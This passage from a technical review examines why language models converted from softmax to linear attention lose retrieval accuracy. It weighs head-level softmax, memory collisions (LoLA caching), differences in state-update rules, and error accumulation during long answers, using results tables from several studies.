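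The argument combines two properties, the shared denominator and the sharpness of the exponential, and conversion experiments partly separate them. Moudgil and colleagues restored the denominator in their converted model and saw only marginal gains in preliminary runs. Benfeghoul and colleagues kept the denominator and changed the function inside the feature map. Using linear attention alone and no fine-tuning, Mistral scored 46.9 with a softmax over the map's entries and 46.1 with exponentials, but only 36.1 with ReLU. Sharp weights therefore seem to matter more than the denominator, at least on short questions.

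Xu and colleagues' own remedy restores competition among heads rather than tokens. For each token, one softmax over the heads decides how strongly each head stores it, and another decides how strongly each head's memory contributes to the output. They trained models with 340 million parameters from scratch, so these results don't concern conversion directly. On three tests of finding information in real documents, the average accuracies were:

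| Model | Without the head softmax | With it |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 20.0 | 24.4 |
| GLA | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| Softmax transformer | 49.5 | – |

The gain is nearly zero for Gated DeltaNet, which already manages its state well. The results are less consistent on artificial texts. Gated DeltaNet's accuracy rose from 3.6 to 89.4 percent at finding a long random identifier among 1,000 tokens, but fell from 67.8 to 57.0 percent at finding a number among 4,000 tokens.

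The storage gate may produce these gains by using limited memory better rather than through competition between heads, since it also determines which head's memory each token occupies. Gates computed independently for each head would test this, because they could also improve memory use but without competition.

Xu and colleagues also found that the perplexity benefit grew from 2.4 to 6.7 when they split a GLA model of fixed size into 16 heads instead of 4. They attribute this to having more heads to choose between. But the 16 heads, each a quarter as wide, have only a quarter as much total state, which could explain why the model without the head softmax did worse.

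### How much a limited state can hold

When many tokens share one state, reading it with one token's key also returns parts of other tokens' values. *LoLA* (McDermott, Heath and Parhi, 2025) calls this a memory collision. Keys whose feature maps are orthogonal don't interfere, but a state with D rows allows at most D mutually orthogonal directions. An exponential feature map always leaves some interference, because every entry is positive and so any two keys overlap.

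LoLA reduces collisions in an already converted model without any training. For each key and value, it measures how far the value that the state returns is from the true one. It keeps the pairs with the largest errors in a small cache, where they get ordinary softmax weights, and leaves the rest to the state. McDermott and colleagues applied this to a LoLCATs version of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on finding a number in 4,000 tokens of filler:

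| Memory besides the state | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Window of 64 tokens | 0.6% |
| Window of 512 tokens | 8.8% |
| Window of 256 tokens and 256 cached pairs | 97.4% |

The last two rows have the same number of exact pairs, so the improvement comes from choosing the right ones. This improvement doesn't by itself rule out missing competition as a cause, because caching a pair restores both its exact key and its place in a sharp softmax.

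Changing the rule for choosing which pairs to cache gives a cleaner test of whether inaccurate weights are the main problem. On texts of 512 tokens, caching the pairs recalled least accurately from the state gave 99.0 percent accuracy. Caching the pairs whose linear weights differed most from their softmax weights gave 11.4 percent, less than the 29.4 percent from using a longer window. If inaccurate weights were the main problem, correcting the worst of them should have helped more.

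The task suits LoLA's rule well because an unusual number stands out from repetitive filler. When the target was a long random identifier in 2,000 tokens of text, the same combination of window and cache found it only 27.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.6 percent for a plain window of equal size. The underlying model is also of the type whose linear part contributed almost nothing in tests by Benfeghoul and colleagues, so a model with a better linear part might need the cache less.

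Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, come closer to isolating how a model manages its state. They converted the same 1.7-billion-parameter model in seven ways, with the same recipe and 10 billion tokens each. None of the seven uses a softmax over tokens. The accuracy at finding a hidden number was:

| Replacement for softmax attention | 512 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
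|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.4% | 97.8% | 29.8% |
| DeltaNet (overwriting without fading) | 98.8% | 96.2% | 0% |
| xLSTM (learned gates for storing and fading) | 95.8% | 78.0% | 8.4% |
| Kimi (overwriting, with separate fading rates) | 33.4% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| GLA | 10.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
| RetNet | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain linear attention | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The absence of a softmax can't explain differences among models that all lack one. It also doesn't prevent retrieval from short texts, since Gated DeltaNet is nearly perfect at 1,000 tokens. But it retrieved only 16.4 percent of long random identifiers at 512 tokens, so the amount of information matters as well as the distance. The last column is less informative because the training texts were probably only 512 tokens long, and models often fail on texts longer than those they were trained on.

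Kimi's update rule becomes Gated DeltaNet's if all its fading rates are equal, so in principle its state can do everything Gated DeltaNet's can. Its much lower accuracy must therefore come at least partly from the weights training produced, not from a limit on what its state can hold. Haller and colleagues conclude that extra training doesn't close the gaps between architectures, but this comparison suggests that a different training method might.

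### Errors in long answers

Raje and colleagues give a third explanation. When a converted model makes a small mistake while writing, the mistake becomes part of its input, which changes its state and makes further mistakes more likely. Training on fixed text never exposes the model to such states, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. Earlier converted models often collapsed into repetition or unrelated prose during long answers, which fits this explanation.

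To test this, they trained the same half-converted Qwen3 model for equally long on three kinds of text:

| Source of the training text | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The converted model's own output | 87.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Fixed dataset | 78.1% | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The original model's output | 80.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% |

These results were measured after 400 million tokens, on one broad set of mathematics problems and two competitions. Training the model on its own output nearly doubled its score on the competitions, where solutions run to thousands of tokens. This is good evidence that mistakes build up over long answers.

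Errors accumulating in the model's own output can't explain most failures to retrieve, because in retrieval tests the model reads a fixed text and answers with only a few tokens. If the number is missing from the state when the model finishes reading, it was lost before the model began to answer. Raje and colleagues ran the three-way comparison only on mathematics, so it doesn't show which part of their training restored retrieval.

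The comparison also does not show that linear attention causes the accumulating mistakes. A softmax model's earlier errors also become part of its input, and training on a model's own output commonly improves softmax models. Repeating the comparison with a softmax model that starts out equally weak would show how much of the benefit depends on the fixed-size state.
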